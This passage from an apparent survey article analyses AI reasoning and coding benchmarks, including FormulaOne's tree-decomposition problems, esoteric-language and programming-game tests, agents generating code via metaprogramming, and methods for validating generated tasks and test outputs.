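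| Vertices so far | Last vertex in: count | Last vertex in: sum | Last vertex out: count | Last vertex out: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The last row follows from the one above it. Vertex c can join only the two sets without b, which have a total weight of 1. Adding c to both raises that total by 2 × 3, to 7, so the program needs the number of sets as well as their total weight. Leaving c out keeps all three earlier sets, whose weights add up to 2 + 1 = 3. This gives 2 + 3 = 5 sets with a total weight of 7 + 3 = 10.

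A path of a thousand vertices takes a thousand such steps, although it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The method works because only the last vertex can affect which vertices may come next. The state is whatever a program must record about the past to continue correctly, and here it is a single yes or no.

### Tree decompositions and Courcelle's theorem

The same idea works on any graph that is enough like a tree. A tree decomposition covers the graph with small overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Every edge must lie inside at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form one connected piece of the tree. For the path, the bags {a, b} and {b, c} are enough. The treewidth of a graph is one less than the size of the largest bag in the decomposition that makes this bag as small as possible. It is 1 for a path and at most 3 in the task with 94 vertices.

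The program works from the leaves of the tree to its root. At each step it introduces a vertex into the current bag, forgets one, or joins two branches with the same bag. A forgotten vertex gains no new neighbours, because adjacent vertices must share a bag. The state therefore only has to record how the forgotten vertices affect those still in the bag.

Courcelle proved in 1990 that, for each formula in monadic second-order logic and each limit on treewidth, some dynamic program solves the corresponding problem in time proportional to the number of vertices. The proof shows how to build the program, but the number of states can be astronomical. The hard part of a FormulaOne problem is finding a state compact enough for a usable solution.

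### Why a short formula can need a subtle state

For independent sets, the program only needs to record which vertices of the bag are in the set, so a bag of four vertices has at most 2⁴ = 16 states. In a dominating set, every vertex outside the set has a neighbour inside it. The program therefore needs three labels: in the set, outside with a neighbour in the set, and outside with no such neighbour yet. A bag of four then has at most 3⁴ = 81 states, and the program discards a set if a vertex with the third label leaves the bag.

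In the FormulaOne task that allows 94 vertices, a valid set contains no induced square, which is four vertices joined in a ring with no edge across either diagonal. The formula fits on one line, but a solution has to record more than which vertices are in the set.

Suppose the graph is a single square a–b–c–d. The program has forgotten b, has a and c in the bag and in the set, and is about to introduce d. Adding d to the set completes a square only if b is also in the set. The bag is the same either way, so the state needs an extra entry for whether a and c share a forgotten neighbour in the set. The program needs such an entry for every non-adjacent pair of selected vertices in the bag. With four vertices in the bag, this gives up to 113 states. With ten vertices, all selected, there can be 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion.

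The entry is also easy to misapply. A program that rejects a set whenever a and c have two common neighbours will reject too many sets, because the two neighbours may be adjacent, which puts a diagonal across the square.

For some problems, a fact from graph theory makes the state much smaller. One task asks for sets with no induced path of three edges and no odd cycle. Tracking odd cycles separately would greatly enlarge the state, but Beniamini and colleagues prove that a set with no such paths and no triangles has no odd cycles. A triangle always fits inside one bag, so the program can check for triangles there without recording anything.

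### A faulty worked solution

To show how hard the problems are, the paper gives a full solution to one of them, which it describes as having at least 15 interdependent steps. The task is to find the maximal cluster sets. A set of vertices is a cluster set if it splits into separate groups, with every vertex adjacent to all the others in its group. It is maximal if adding any other vertex would break this rule.

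The printed solution is wrong, as the path a–b–c shows. The maximal cluster sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, since all three vertices together break the rule. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. The printed state records whether a vertex in the set has a forgotten neighbour in the set, but it doesn't record this for vertices outside the set. After the program selects a, leaves out b and forgets a, the state doesn't show that b was next to a selected vertex. When the program reaches c, it therefore treats b as a vertex that could still be added, even though b would join a to c, so it rejects {a, c} and returns 8.

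The mistake doesn't affect the benchmark's expected answers, which come from a brute-force solver on small graphs. But it suggests that experts can also miss a case.

### The 2025 scores

The generator turns each formula into a problem description, a brute-force solver and a set of tests. It is only partly automatic, because each formula also comes with an outline of a workable state, which it uses to estimate a reasonable running time. Programs may take up to 100 times as long as the estimate. Beniamini and colleagues released 120 hard problems and 100 simpler warm-up problems.

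The models had a lot of help. The framework reads the graph, supplies the tree decomposition and goes through the bags in order. The model writes only five functions, which start the table, introduce a vertex, forget a vertex, join two branches and read off the final answer. The prompt explains the method and includes three worked solutions, chosen from areas where models had struggled.

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had ten attempts at each of the 120 problems, and each model solved one. o3-Pro and Grok 4 Heavy had only one attempt per problem because they already combine several samples internally. o3-Pro solved one problem and Grok 4 Heavy solved none. All four ran at their highest reasoning settings, and Grok also had internet access. The models did substantially better on the warm-up problems. On a small selection of problems, the researchers asked for the tree decomposition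 as well, and no attempt succeeded.

Many errors came from programs that made decisions too early. In a task about connected sets, for example, a program might discard a set because its parts were not yet connected, even though a later vertex could join them. Other programs missed some of the ways a small pattern, such as a square, can be spread across forgotten and current vertices. Some enforced the right rule around each vertex but accepted sets that were wrong as a whole.

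Some programs also counted the same set several times. Suppose the task is to count sets that contain at least one edge, and the state records which edge the program found. A triangle has three edges, so the program counts it three times. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of error was.

These scores are from July 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. The researchers' company later opened a leaderboard, AAI's *FormulaOne*, which sorts the problems into tiers named Shallow, Deeper and Deepest. By December 2025, the page that hosted it, double-ai's *FormulaOne-Leaderboard*, showed only an error message. There seem to be no public scores for 2026 models.

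### Depth or unfamiliarity

Beniamini and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity can't explain the failures, because every problem comes from the same logic and is the kind of algorithmic coding task that models train on heavily. They conjecture that the main obstacle is depth, meaning the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another.

The warm-up scores support part of this. The warm-up problems use the same format, prompt and method, so the models evidently understood the setting. But problems from one logic can differ greatly in familiarity. Textbooks and lecture notes explain how to find independent and dominating sets on a tree decomposition, while few people have ever written a program for maximal cluster sets. The simpler problems are probably also better known, so the gap in scores between the two sets of problems probably reflects both depth and familiarity.

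The solutions also seem too short for their length alone to explain the low scores. One success in 120 problems with ten attempts each implies a success rate of about 0.08% per attempt, if all problems are equally hard and attempts are independent. If a solution takes 15 independent steps, the model would get each step right only about 62% of the time. A model that got 95% of the steps right would solve 46% of the problems on the first attempt. These assumptions are crude, since a model may make the same mistake in all ten attempts. Even so, the models were probably failing to find some of the steps at all, rather than making occasional mistakes in a long but manageable argument.

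A fairer test of depth would compare obscure properties that need a small state with equally obscure ones that need a large state. It could also include well-known problems with large states, such as finding a route that visits every vertex exactly once. Most of the information needed for this test is already available, because the generator has an outline of a state for every formula.

FormulaOne tests algorithmic reasoning better than a chain of list operations does. The prompt gives the general method but not the state to track, so a model that has not seen the property before has to work out the state itself.

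### What the optimality claims lost in October 2026

The paper also ties its problems to a conjecture about the satisfiability problem, or SAT. An instance of SAT has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three parts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. Its strong version, SETH, is that there is no single number c below 2 for which SAT can be solved in about cⁿ steps at every clause length.

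SETH can be used to prove that some programs on tree decompositions are about as fast as possible. In 2011, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh showed that if SETH holds, no algorithm for independent sets on graphs of treewidth w runs in (2 − ε)^w steps times a polynomial in the size of the graph. The simple method with about 2^w states would then be essentially optimal. Beniamini and colleagues claim this kind of optimality for a large portion of their problems, and point out that a model would refute SETH if it found a much faster algorithm.

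In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses directly. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments for any fixed clause length in

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for large enough n the total is below 2^(εn) for every ε.

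The 2011 theorem is still correct, but it depends on an assumption that is false, so it no longer shows that the 2^w method is optimal. FormulaOne's claims of optimality are now unproven for the same reason. They may still be true, since nobody has used the refutation to speed up these programs. Such questions are open again in other areas, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes this for approximation algorithms in geometry.

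Brunner and colleagues recover many lower bounds from an older and weaker 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but their method is too coarse to support FormulaOne's claims. For a problem with treewidth k, it rules out running times such as 2^(k^0.99), ignoring polynomial factors. It can't rule out 1.9^k, which must be ruled out to show that 2^k is optimal.

tw-SETH, a conjecture about SAT on tree-like inputs, is a better replacement. It rules out solving 3-SAT in (2 − ε)^w steps, again up to a polynomial factor, when the input comes with a tree decomposition of width w. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) uses it to prove new lower bounds, and notes that it follows from the version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length, which the October results leave open. Some of FormulaOne's claims could therefore be supported again, but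 each needs a proof from tw-SETH. With such a proof, a faster program would refute tw-SETH instead of SETH.

The refutation also doesn't make the FormulaOne problems easier, because the programs that solve them already run in linear time on tree-like graphs. Even on general graphs, the new SAT algorithms don't obviously help when a solution has to be connected. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the natural translation of such a problem into SAT needs about n log n variables, which makes the new bound no longer subexponential in n.

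### An algorithm nobody had published

The refutation is also evidence about the models' abilities. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

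By any reasonable definition, the model derived a procedure it had not seen before. Recall could explain a program for the Tower of Hanoi, but no algorithm this fast was available to memorize, and most of the field had built on the assumption that none existed. The model did have published ideas to work with. Both refutations rely on algebraic methods for tensors, which are tables of numbers with several dimensions, and Anthropic's references include a 2024 paper by Björklund and Kaski that connects a conjecture about tensors with one about the hardness of a covering problem. But researchers normally build new algorithms from published ideas too, so this hardly counts against the model.

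The result doesn't show how often models can do this, because the provenance statement doesn't include the number of failed runs or of other problems the model tried. The model also wrote more than 200 times the 64,000 tokens that the Apple team allowed for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, so a single lucky run is a less likely explanation. Still, a model that can invent an algorithm after millions of tokens may fail a FormulaOne problem on an ordinary token budget.

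A coding benchmark would also have missed the invention, because the new algorithms have no advantage at any size a computer can handle. Even ignoring the unknown constant in the formula, the exponent for a million variables is about 97% of n. The real algorithms are far worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the type Anthropic's model found could begin to help with general 3-SAT at about 2^6000 variables.

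The new algorithm would therefore score no higher than exhaustive search on hidden tests whose inputs fit in a computer, and both would fail if the tests had a time limit, so only a proof can distinguish them.

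## Unfamiliar programming languages and machines

FormulaOne problems are hard because of their algorithms. A tester can instead keep the algorithm simple and require an unfamiliar language. Any current coding model can write a Python function that sorts a list, but having memorized that function is of little use if the answer has to be in a language without variables or one invented for the test. The model then has to work out from the documentation how to build even basic operations.

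### Manufactoria

Manufactoria is the part of DELTA that Sun and colleagues designed to be unfamiliar, while BouncingSim asks for ordinary Python. It comes from a 2010 browser game in which the player places parts on a grid to build a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours such as RBB (red, blue, blue). The factory must send robots with the right tapes to the exit and reject the rest. Sun and colleagues replaced the grid with their own text language and wrote new puzzles for it.

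A program in this language is a list of named nodes. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different node for each colour. A painter adds a colour to the back of the tape. Some pullers handle red and blue, others yellow and green. The language has no variables, counters or arithmetic. A robot that circles forever counts as rejected.

One puzzle is to accept every tape that contains BRRR, a blue followed by three reds. If the tape has only red and blue, four pullers are enough. Each puller represents how much of the pattern the factory has just read.

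| Node | Matched so far | Next node if red | Next node if blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | nothing | s0 | s1 |
| s1 | B | s2 | s1 |
| s2 | BR | s3 | s1 |
| s3 | BRR | exit | s1 |

A robot with the tape BBRRR starts at s0, goes to s1, stays there for the second blue, and then passes through s2 and s3 to the exit.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, planned the right states for this puzzle, but its program rejected the robot at the first colour out of place. It would therefore accept only tapes that begin with BRRR, although BBRRR would pass according to the model's explanation. The program also lacked the keyword that makes each node a puller. After reinforcement learning on this family, the same model wrote a correct program.

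The method in the table is a finite automaton, a standard textbook tool for finding a pattern in text, so a model may only need to recall it and write it in the new syntax.

Puzzles with painters are less like textbook exercises. In one, the factory must put BR at the front of the tape, although painters can only add to the back. One solution is to paint yellow, blue and red onto the back, move colours from the front to the back one at a time until yellow is at the front, and then remove the yellow. The tape RB becomes RBYBR, then BYBRR, then YBRRB, and finally BRRB.

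The generator makes new puzzles by changing the colour pattern or a number in the task. Sun and colleagues built 14 task families and sorted them into four tiers.

| Tier | Families | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | Accept tapes that start with BR |
| Easy | 4 | Accept tapes that contain RYY |
| Medium | 3 | Put BR at the beginning of the tape |
| Hard | 4 | Read blue as 1 and red as 0, and add 8 to the number |

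In September 2025, only GPT-5 had any real success on the medium tier, where the other three models scored close to zero. None of the four solved the hard tier. These results are partly circular, because Sun and colleagues assigned the tiers by the average scores of four models. A family is in the hard tier because models failed on it, so failing there isn't evidence of a natural limit.

### EsoLang-Bench

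Instead of inventing a language, a tester can pick one that hardly anybody uses. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five esoteric languages, which hobbyists create as jokes or challenges:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells.
- Befunge-98 programs sit on a grid, and execution can turn in four directions.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
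- Unlambda has functions but no variables.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' lines do the arithmetic.

In May 2026, GitHub listed 684,596 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The problems are the same in every language, and a program must pass six tests to solve one. The set is fixed and public, not generated, so a tester can vary only the language and the tier. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on November 1, 2026.

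GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the best result by any of five models was 9 of 80 (11.2%). GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times, using feedback that included the tests' inputs and expected outputs. No model solved a problem above the easiest tier in any of these languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

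Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but the scores in their table give only about a quarter of a point. The examples were also among the 80 test problems, so a model that just copied them would score 3.8%. Only five of the 25 combinations of model and language reached that score. Either the testers withheld an example when the model had to solve that problem, which the paper doesn't mention, or many models failed to copy a program they had just been shown.

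The score of zero on Whitespace has a similar weakness, since part of the failure was in following the output format. The language ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected any program that contained them, and models kept adding English introductions and formatting marks. A more lenient interpreter might not have made these programs work, because it would have treated the spaces between English words as instructions.

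In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs, and it failed more often from wrong output than from invalid code. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of its programs were invalid.

Sharma and Chopra think the gap exists mainly because models have seen so little code in these languages. But the languages are also difficult by design. In Brainfuck, for example, adding two cells takes a six-character loop, [->+<], which subtracts 1 from the current cell and adds 1 to the next one until the current cell is zero. If the cells hold 3 and 4, they end up holding 0 and 7.

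The benchmark's addition problem is much harder than that. The numbers arrive as text, some are negative, and one of the sums is 1,000, but a cell can hold only values from 0 to 255. The program has to read the digits one by one, store them in separate cells, carry, handle minus signs and turn the result back into text. Changing the language therefore changes the algorithm too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only an invented language, with equally complex syntax and different amounts of training exposure, could separate the two explanations.

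### The same problems with an interpreter and files

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reversed this result by giving agents better working conditions. It used the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Agents could edit files, run programs without limit and keep their files from one problem to the next. They had three submissions per problem and could not see the hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

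| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

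GPT-5.4 had solved none of the Whitespace problems in the earlier test but now solved all of them. The low scores in March therefore did not reflect a limit on what the model could do in these languages.

The agents' scores also differ far more on these problems than on familiar code. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are about six points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 62 points apart here. However, GPT-5.4 missed only one problem in 320, so the test is already too easy to measure the stronger models of late 2026.

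The best agents often succeeded by writing programs that generated code in the unfamiliar language. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it directly wrote a program of 1,884 characters that failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program that generates Brainfuck. The Python code names each memory cell, tracks the current position and prints the left or right moves needed to reach another cell. Opus also added functions for copying cells, comparing values and doing decimal arithmetic. The resulting Brainfuck program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests, and Opus reused the Python file for later problems.

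Sharma and colleagues use the term metaprogramming for writing a Python program that generates the code in the target language. Their prompt did not suggest this approach. To measure its effect, they reran the two best agents on Brainfuck and required them to write the code directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Python was not essential, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved 63 and 77 problems with generators in JavaScript, and 55 and 79 with generators in Rust.

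The ban on metaprogramming also took away the command line, so the agents could no longer use scripts for other purposes, such as running many tests at once. This may explain part of the drop.

Even so, 29 is far more than the five Brainfuck problems that GPT-5.4 solved at best in March. If the two studies are compared directly, better working conditions account for about 24 of the 74 additional problems, and generated code accounts for the other 50. This split is rough because the studies also differ in the number of attempts and in what the prompt explains about each language.

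Sharma and colleagues limit their claim about metaprogramming to Brainfuck and Befunge-98 because, they say, agents can often write the other two languages directly. This is doubtful for Whitespace. They warn in their appendix that ordinary text editing tends to corrupt Whitespace programs, and Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line translator for the language before attempting the first problem.

### Advice and helper code

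If the strong agents had only found a clever trick, explaining it to the weaker agents should help them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave the weaker agents a page of advice drawn mostly from the work of Opus 4.6. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, test with negative numbers and fix the generator instead of the generated code. In a second condition, the agents also received some of the helper code behind the advice, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

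| Language | Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98 | Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, while code brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middling agents had the idea but could not build the tools to carry it out.

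This is convincing for Brainfuck, but the result is less surprising than it looks because the helper code already handles decimal arithmetic and printing, which account for most of the difficulty of these problems in Brainfuck. An agent with this code can add two integers in a few function calls, though Haiku 4.5 still failed.

The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only helper code for that language was a simulator, and the agents already had an interpreter. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 15 problems with advice and 64 with the simulator. Better debugging is a likely reason, since an agent can change a simulator to print each step, but the study doesn't test this.

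Extra interpreter runs did not make up for the lack of a strategy. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited. With more runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both.

### Instruction sets from programming games

Some computer games have the player program an imaginary machine with very few instructions. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tests models on a fixed set of 92 tasks based on five such games. In Human Resource Machine, the program moves values one at a time between an input, an output and a few storage places. TIS-100 has a grid of 12 small processors that run separate programs and pass numbers to each other. In MHRD, the model builds circuits from a single kind of logic gate. BOX-256 programs draw a picture on a grid that is also the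 memory that stores the program.

The fifth game, SIC-1, has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. Addition takes two subtractions. To add 4 to 3, the program subtracts 4 from a cell holding 0, which gives −4, and then subtracts −4 from 3, which gives 7.

The September 2026 results cover 14 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the leading models would perform. Gemma-4 31B did best, solving 23 tasks on the first attempt and 56 after up to five attempts with feedback. Across all models, the share of solved tasks rose from 10% to 21% with feedback. No model solved any of the ten BOX-256 tasks.

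Many programs were invalid and never ran, including 89% of first attempts in SIC-1 and 72% in Human Resource Machine. Phi-4-Reasoning solved one task on the first attempt and 24 after feedback, which suggests that its main obstacle was the format. On one BOX-256 task, Gemma-4 returned some of its reasoning in place of code. The score of zero on BOX-256 is therefore weak evidence that the models could not devise the programs.

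Pola and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 grade each model's plan and program separately, from 0 to 3. Plans scored higher than programs by an average of 0.96 points in BOX-256, 0.94 in SIC-1, 0.84 in TIS-100, 0.81 in Human Resource Machine and 0.06 in MHRD. But every solved task automatically gets 3 for both, so the average gap shrinks as models solve more tasks. Among unsolved tasks, the gap is about 1.0 to 1.2 points in the first four games and about 0.15 in MHRD.

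So these models often had a roughly workable plan that they could not turn into a program, much like the agents that received advice without code. However, a single model assigned the grades, and a vague plan is easier to approve than a program that has to run. Some of the successes may also involve recall, since Pola and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may contain solutions to the games.

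### Whether generating the code avoids the test

On one reading of the agent study, metaprogramming defeats the purpose of the test, which is to make the agent work without a familiar language. The agent writes a program in Python, one of the languages it knows best, and that program generates the Brainfuck. The relevant scores would then be 27 and 29 out of 80, and the 99.7% would mostly show that GPT-5.4 is good at Python.

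The agent still has to do the difficult part, which is working out how to add numbers of any length using only single steps, loops and moves to the left or right. Python's plus sign doesn't help with this on a machine whose cells stop at 255. The agent then uses Python to write out the procedure without slips. Human programmers deal with low-level machines in the same way when they write compilers. The failure of the advice also counts against calling the method a trick, because a trick would have worked once somebody explained it.

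This second reading fits algorithmic reasoning better, because an agent can derive a procedure for an unfamiliar machine without typing every symbol itself. The direct-writing score is still useful, but it mainly measures how well a model keeps track of a long and fragile program, which is closer to carrying out the moves of the Tower of Hanoi than to finding the method.

The 99.7% is still weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. An agent does most of the new work once, when it builds the generator. After that, each problem is close to an ordinary Python exercise, and the models in the March test solved nearly all of those. The 79 Brainfuck successes therefore amount to far fewer than 79 separate demonstrations of reasoning. The agent may also have partly recalled how to build the generator, because hobbyists have for years published compilers that produce Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues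 cannot inspect the training data and do not claim that the languages are new to the models.

They propose building a new language for the purpose. Manufactoria is already close to a new language, although its rules have been public since September 2025. A tester could change the rules, give an agent an interpreter for the new version, and compare the agent's scores with and without permission to generate programs. In the puzzles about finding a colour pattern, a short Python script could solve the whole family by building the table of nodes for any pattern. Writing that script requires a better understanding of the problem than filling in four nodes by hand.

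## Checking generated tasks and the answers to them

A tester who generates thousands of tasks can't read them all, so programs have to find the faulty ones. Suppose a language model writes this task: given a list of up to 200,000 integers between −1 billion and 1 billion, find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list.

A task to find the largest sum of a contiguous stretch of a list is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the stretch may be empty. The answer for [−3, −1, −2] could be −1 or 0, and a model that picks the wrong reading fails. The reference solution may also be wrong, in which case correct programs fail. If the tests are too weak, wrong programs pass. For example, if every test list contains a positive number, a program that wrongly returns 0 for lists of negative numbers can still pass. A task may also have no solution, like the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs,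 and then every model fails.

### Brute force, comparison and voting

Suppose the generator removes the ambiguity by requiring at least one number in the stretch. The tests still need correct outputs, and there is no trusted solution to produce them. The generator starts with a brute-force solver, a slow program so simple that it is unlikely to contain a mistake. The solver adds up every stretch of consecutive numbers and returns the largest sum. A list of eight numbers has only 36 stretches, so the solver can quickly produce answers for thousands of short lists.

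The generator then collects fast programs, usually from several language models. A good one goes through the list once and keeps track of the best sum that ends at the current number, which is either that number alone or that number plus the previous best. For [4, −6, 5, −1, 3] these sums are 4, −2, 5, 4 and 7, so the answer is the largest, 7. The generator runs each fast program on the short lists and discards it if any of its answers differs from the brute-force answer. For example, a program that starts with 0 as the largest sum so far fails on [−3, −1, −2], because it returns 0 instead of −1.

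Short lists can't be used to test whether a program is fast enough or handles large sums, but brute force is too slow for long ones, since a list of 200,000 numbers has 20 billion stretches. The generator instead runs the programs that passed on the short lists and uses the majority output as the expected answer. Suppose three programs passed, and one stores its sums as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion. The sums in the short lists were small enough to fit, but on a long list this program gets a wrong total, and the generator uses the total from the other two. If two of the three had made this mistake, they could have produced the same wrong total, and the generator would have used it as the expected answer.

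*AutoCode* (2025) is a system in which language models write contest problems. It accepts a new problem only if a fast solution and a brute-force solution agree on every test, and it does not use a vote.

### How often UniCode's tests are wrong

The *UniCode* generator of Zheng and colleagues uses brute force, comparison and voting. Each task gets 50 inputs, of which 20 are random, 20 target extreme cases and 10 come directly from a language model. Language models also write the brute-force solvers and the fast programs. If no output gets more than half of the votes on a large input, a strong model such as o4-mini chooses between the two most common outputs. If the model can't choose, the generator drops the input.

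To measure the quality of these tests, Zheng and colleagues built them for 80 existing problems where they had programs known to be correct or incorrect. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force on small inputs only | 91.9 | 81.5 |
| Vote among all fast programs | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Vote among programs that match brute force | 93.8 | 84.3 |
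| Full method | 94.5 | 86.0 |

Most of the improvement over a simple vote comes from discarding the programs that disagree with brute force, and the model that settles split votes adds little.

The 94.5% that Zheng and colleagues call the "test case correctness rate" is the share of correct programs that pass all 50 tests of a task, so individual tests are much more reliable than 94.5%. If errors were independent, about 1% of tasks with ten tests and 2% of tasks with twenty would contain an error. If only 94.5% of individual tests were correct, those shares would be 43% (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and 68%. With 50 tests the share would be 94%, and almost no correct program would pass.

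Errors in the test outputs are probably not independent. If most of the fast programs implement a rule incorrectly, the vote will give wrong outputs for many of that task's inputs without affecting other tasks. In a separate trial on 48 problems, 2.1% of correct programs failed with ten tests per task, 6.0% with 50 and 8.3% with 120. If errors were independent, a failure rate of 2.1% at ten tests would grow to about 22% at 120. The much smaller increase suggests that errors cluster in a few tasks. The evidence is thin, however, because these percentages correspond to roughly one, three and four faulty tasks. Some failures may be due to time limits, which *UniCode* sets at three times the running time of the fastest validated solution.

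Faulty outputs lower a model's score and weak tests raise it, so the two effects can partly cancel. If the rates in the table applied to every model, a model that truly solves 66% of tasks would score 67%. But one that solves 10% would score 22%, and a perfect one would score 94.5%, so the differences between models would look smaller than they are. The tests must catch a larger share of wrong programs than the table's rates imply, at least from some models, because Gemma 3 27B scored 13.0% on the benchmark, and at those rates a model with no correct programs would score 14%.

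The 80 problems were also not new. Five experienced contest programmers reviewed 113 generated problem statements and judged 98.2% valid. About two were faulty, mainly because they described the required output ambiguously. This is good evidence that the statements are valid, but not that the expected outputs are correct. A vote among fast programs is least reliable on the hardest tasks, where most of the programs may share a mistake. A model that avoids the mistake is then marked wrong, which is a serious flaw in a test of reasoning.

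### Three witnesses in BenchEvolver

*BenchEvolver* changes a solution and then writes a problem to match it, so it also has to check that the statement describes what the program does. It compares outputs for the example inputs from three sources: the reference solution, a brute-force solver that a model writes from the statement alone, and a model that reads only the statement and works out the outputs itself.

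Suppose the reference solution to the largest-sum task allows an empty stretch but the statement forbids it. For [−3, −1, −2], the reference solution returns 0 while the other two return −1, so the fault is probably in the reference solution or the statement. If only the brute-force solver gives a different result, it is probably the faulty one. The generator rejects a task after three failed attempts to repair it. It also runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests that are small enough.

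With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, 97.7% of the tasks *BenchEvolver* accepted were valid, compared with 79.3% when the model wrote the statement first instead of changing the solution first. Without its record of earlier successes and failures, *BenchEvolver* reached 86.2%, so the record seems to account for more of the gain than the order of writing. With other models as the writer, the rates ranged from 89.9% to 96.7%.

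These rates depend on the judgment of another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and on tasks made from only 29 to 45 original problems per method. A judge can miss the same ambiguity as the writer. For the final benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, human reviewers also checked every new problem.

Some tasks have no brute-force solution. For scientific programming tasks, *BenchEvolver* instead has a model write up to three solutions from the statement alone, and it accepts the task if the best one passes at least half the tests. This check can reveal a missing convention or assumption in the statement, but a reference solution with a scientific error could easily pass. The paper acknowledges that the check does not certify scientific correctness.

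### AlgoBench's four gates

A task meant to defeat a known algorithm needs a further check to confirm that the old solution fails. *AlgoBench* applies four checks, called gates, to its altered contest problems.

| Gate | Requirement | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1,212 |
| Old solution | The original solution gives a wrong answer or exceeds the time or memory limit | 865 |
| New solution | The new reference solution matches brute force on at least 1,000 small random inputs | 726 |
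| Similarity | The statement is not a close paraphrase and the algorithm or its running time has changed | 639 |
| Running time | The new reference solution is as fast as the task requires | 598 |

The checks accept only 49.3% of candidate tasks. Most often, they reject a candidate because the old solution still solves it, so language models often fail to write a task that defeats a given algorithm. Without this check, the old solution would still solve 38.7% of the accepted tasks. The reference solution would be faulty in 16.8% of tasks if new solutions were not checked.

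Flawed tasks can get through even when the acceptance rate is low. With all four gates in place, the old solution still passes on 3.2% of accepted tasks, or about 19 of the 598, although the first gate is supposed to exclude them. The new reference solution is also checked against brute force only on small inputs, with no vote among several programs to check its output on large ones.

### Checking how a program's running time grows

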